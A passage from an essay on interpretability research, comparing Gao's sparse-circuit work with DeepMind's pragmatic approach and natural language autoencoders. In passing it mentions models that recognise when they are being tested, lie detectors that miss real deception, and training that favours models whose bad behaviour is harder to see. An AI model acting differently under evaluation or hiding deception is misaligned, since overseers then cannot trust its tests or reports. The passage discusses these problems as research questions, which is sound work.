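Gao cites the size of circuits as evidence that the field is advancing. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and does not explain the MLP layers. Gao and colleagues later explained behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the newer method because they trained a special model to get such small circuits. Gao says this makes the two harder to compare, but he expects that the technique can be extended to existing models. He thinks a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model from 2018, is within reach and could teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2. Cammarata has since given a different reason for optimism, claiming that most neurons are already readable.

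One commenter on Gao's post called full understanding unattainable. The commenter argued that answering even one question about a model with certainty requires knowing the whole model, because hidden structure elsewhere could change the answer. The commenter had once hoped that good but imperfect arguments would be enough, but backup heads and heads that work against the right answer had made that seem less realistic. The commenter still wanted most of this research to continue, partly because it may be more likely to apply to future systems. The practical disagreement may therefore be mostly about how many people should work on it.

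### What a proxy task can miss

The main criticism of the pragmatic approach, contained in Gao's comparison with random settings, is that a method can succeed at a task without teaching anyone why. Subtracting the steering vector from Claude Sonnet 4.5 was useful, but it didn't explain how the model recognises a test or show whether the next model will do it the same way. In the discussion of DeepMind's announcement, one critic added that scientists such as Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their discoveries would be good for. Researchers who must justify each project by its practical effect may never start the most important ones.

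A commenter on Gao's post raised a further problem with pragmatic methods. Developers often use them to find a signal of bad behaviour and then train or select models to reduce that signal, which also favours models in which it is harder to see. A full explanation of the behaviour might let developers find and correct its cause.

DeepMind's researchers accept part of this. They warn that a lie detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark by recognising only models that openly plan to lie, while missing real deception. They also agree that some people should do basic research driven by curiosity, though they say their team disagrees about how many. They think the field already does too much of this work because researchers enjoy it. They give no figures for this, and it would be hard to measure.

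### A return to the scaling attitude?

Supporters of pragmatic interpretability judge methods by results, prefer simple ones and do not wait for a theory. This partly resembles the attitude that once made interpretability seem unnecessary. The critic who brought up Newton also said that deep learning researchers, especially those focused on scaling, had put the attempt to understand thinking on hold to improve results that were easier to measure. Hendrycks and Hiscott approvingly cite Breiman's view that opaque systems can be far more powerful than neat formulas.

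Interpretability differs from scaling-law research mainly in what researchers examine. Kaplan and colleagues could predict a model's loss from its size without knowing what any neuron did. Anthropic's team changed its priorities partly because observing a model from outside no longer seemed enough, and its new methods read or change activations. The purposes also differ, since lower loss is no evidence that a model behaves well when it detects that it is being tested.

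DeepMind's rules allow something closer to the old attitude. A researcher who can solve the problem by reading a model's output is supposed to stop there, as the team did with the shutdown experiment. This is sensible when a simple experiment can confirm the answer, as changing the prompt did there, but it becomes riskier as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Natural language autoencoders draw more on scaling than either announcement suggests. People spent months describing ten curve detectors by hand, whereas an autoencoder's language model learns to write the descriptions, which become more informative with more training. Sutton had recommended general methods that improve with computation as a way to make AI more capable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use such a method to find out what a model represents, but they have not shown that it can recover the algorithm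 in the weights.
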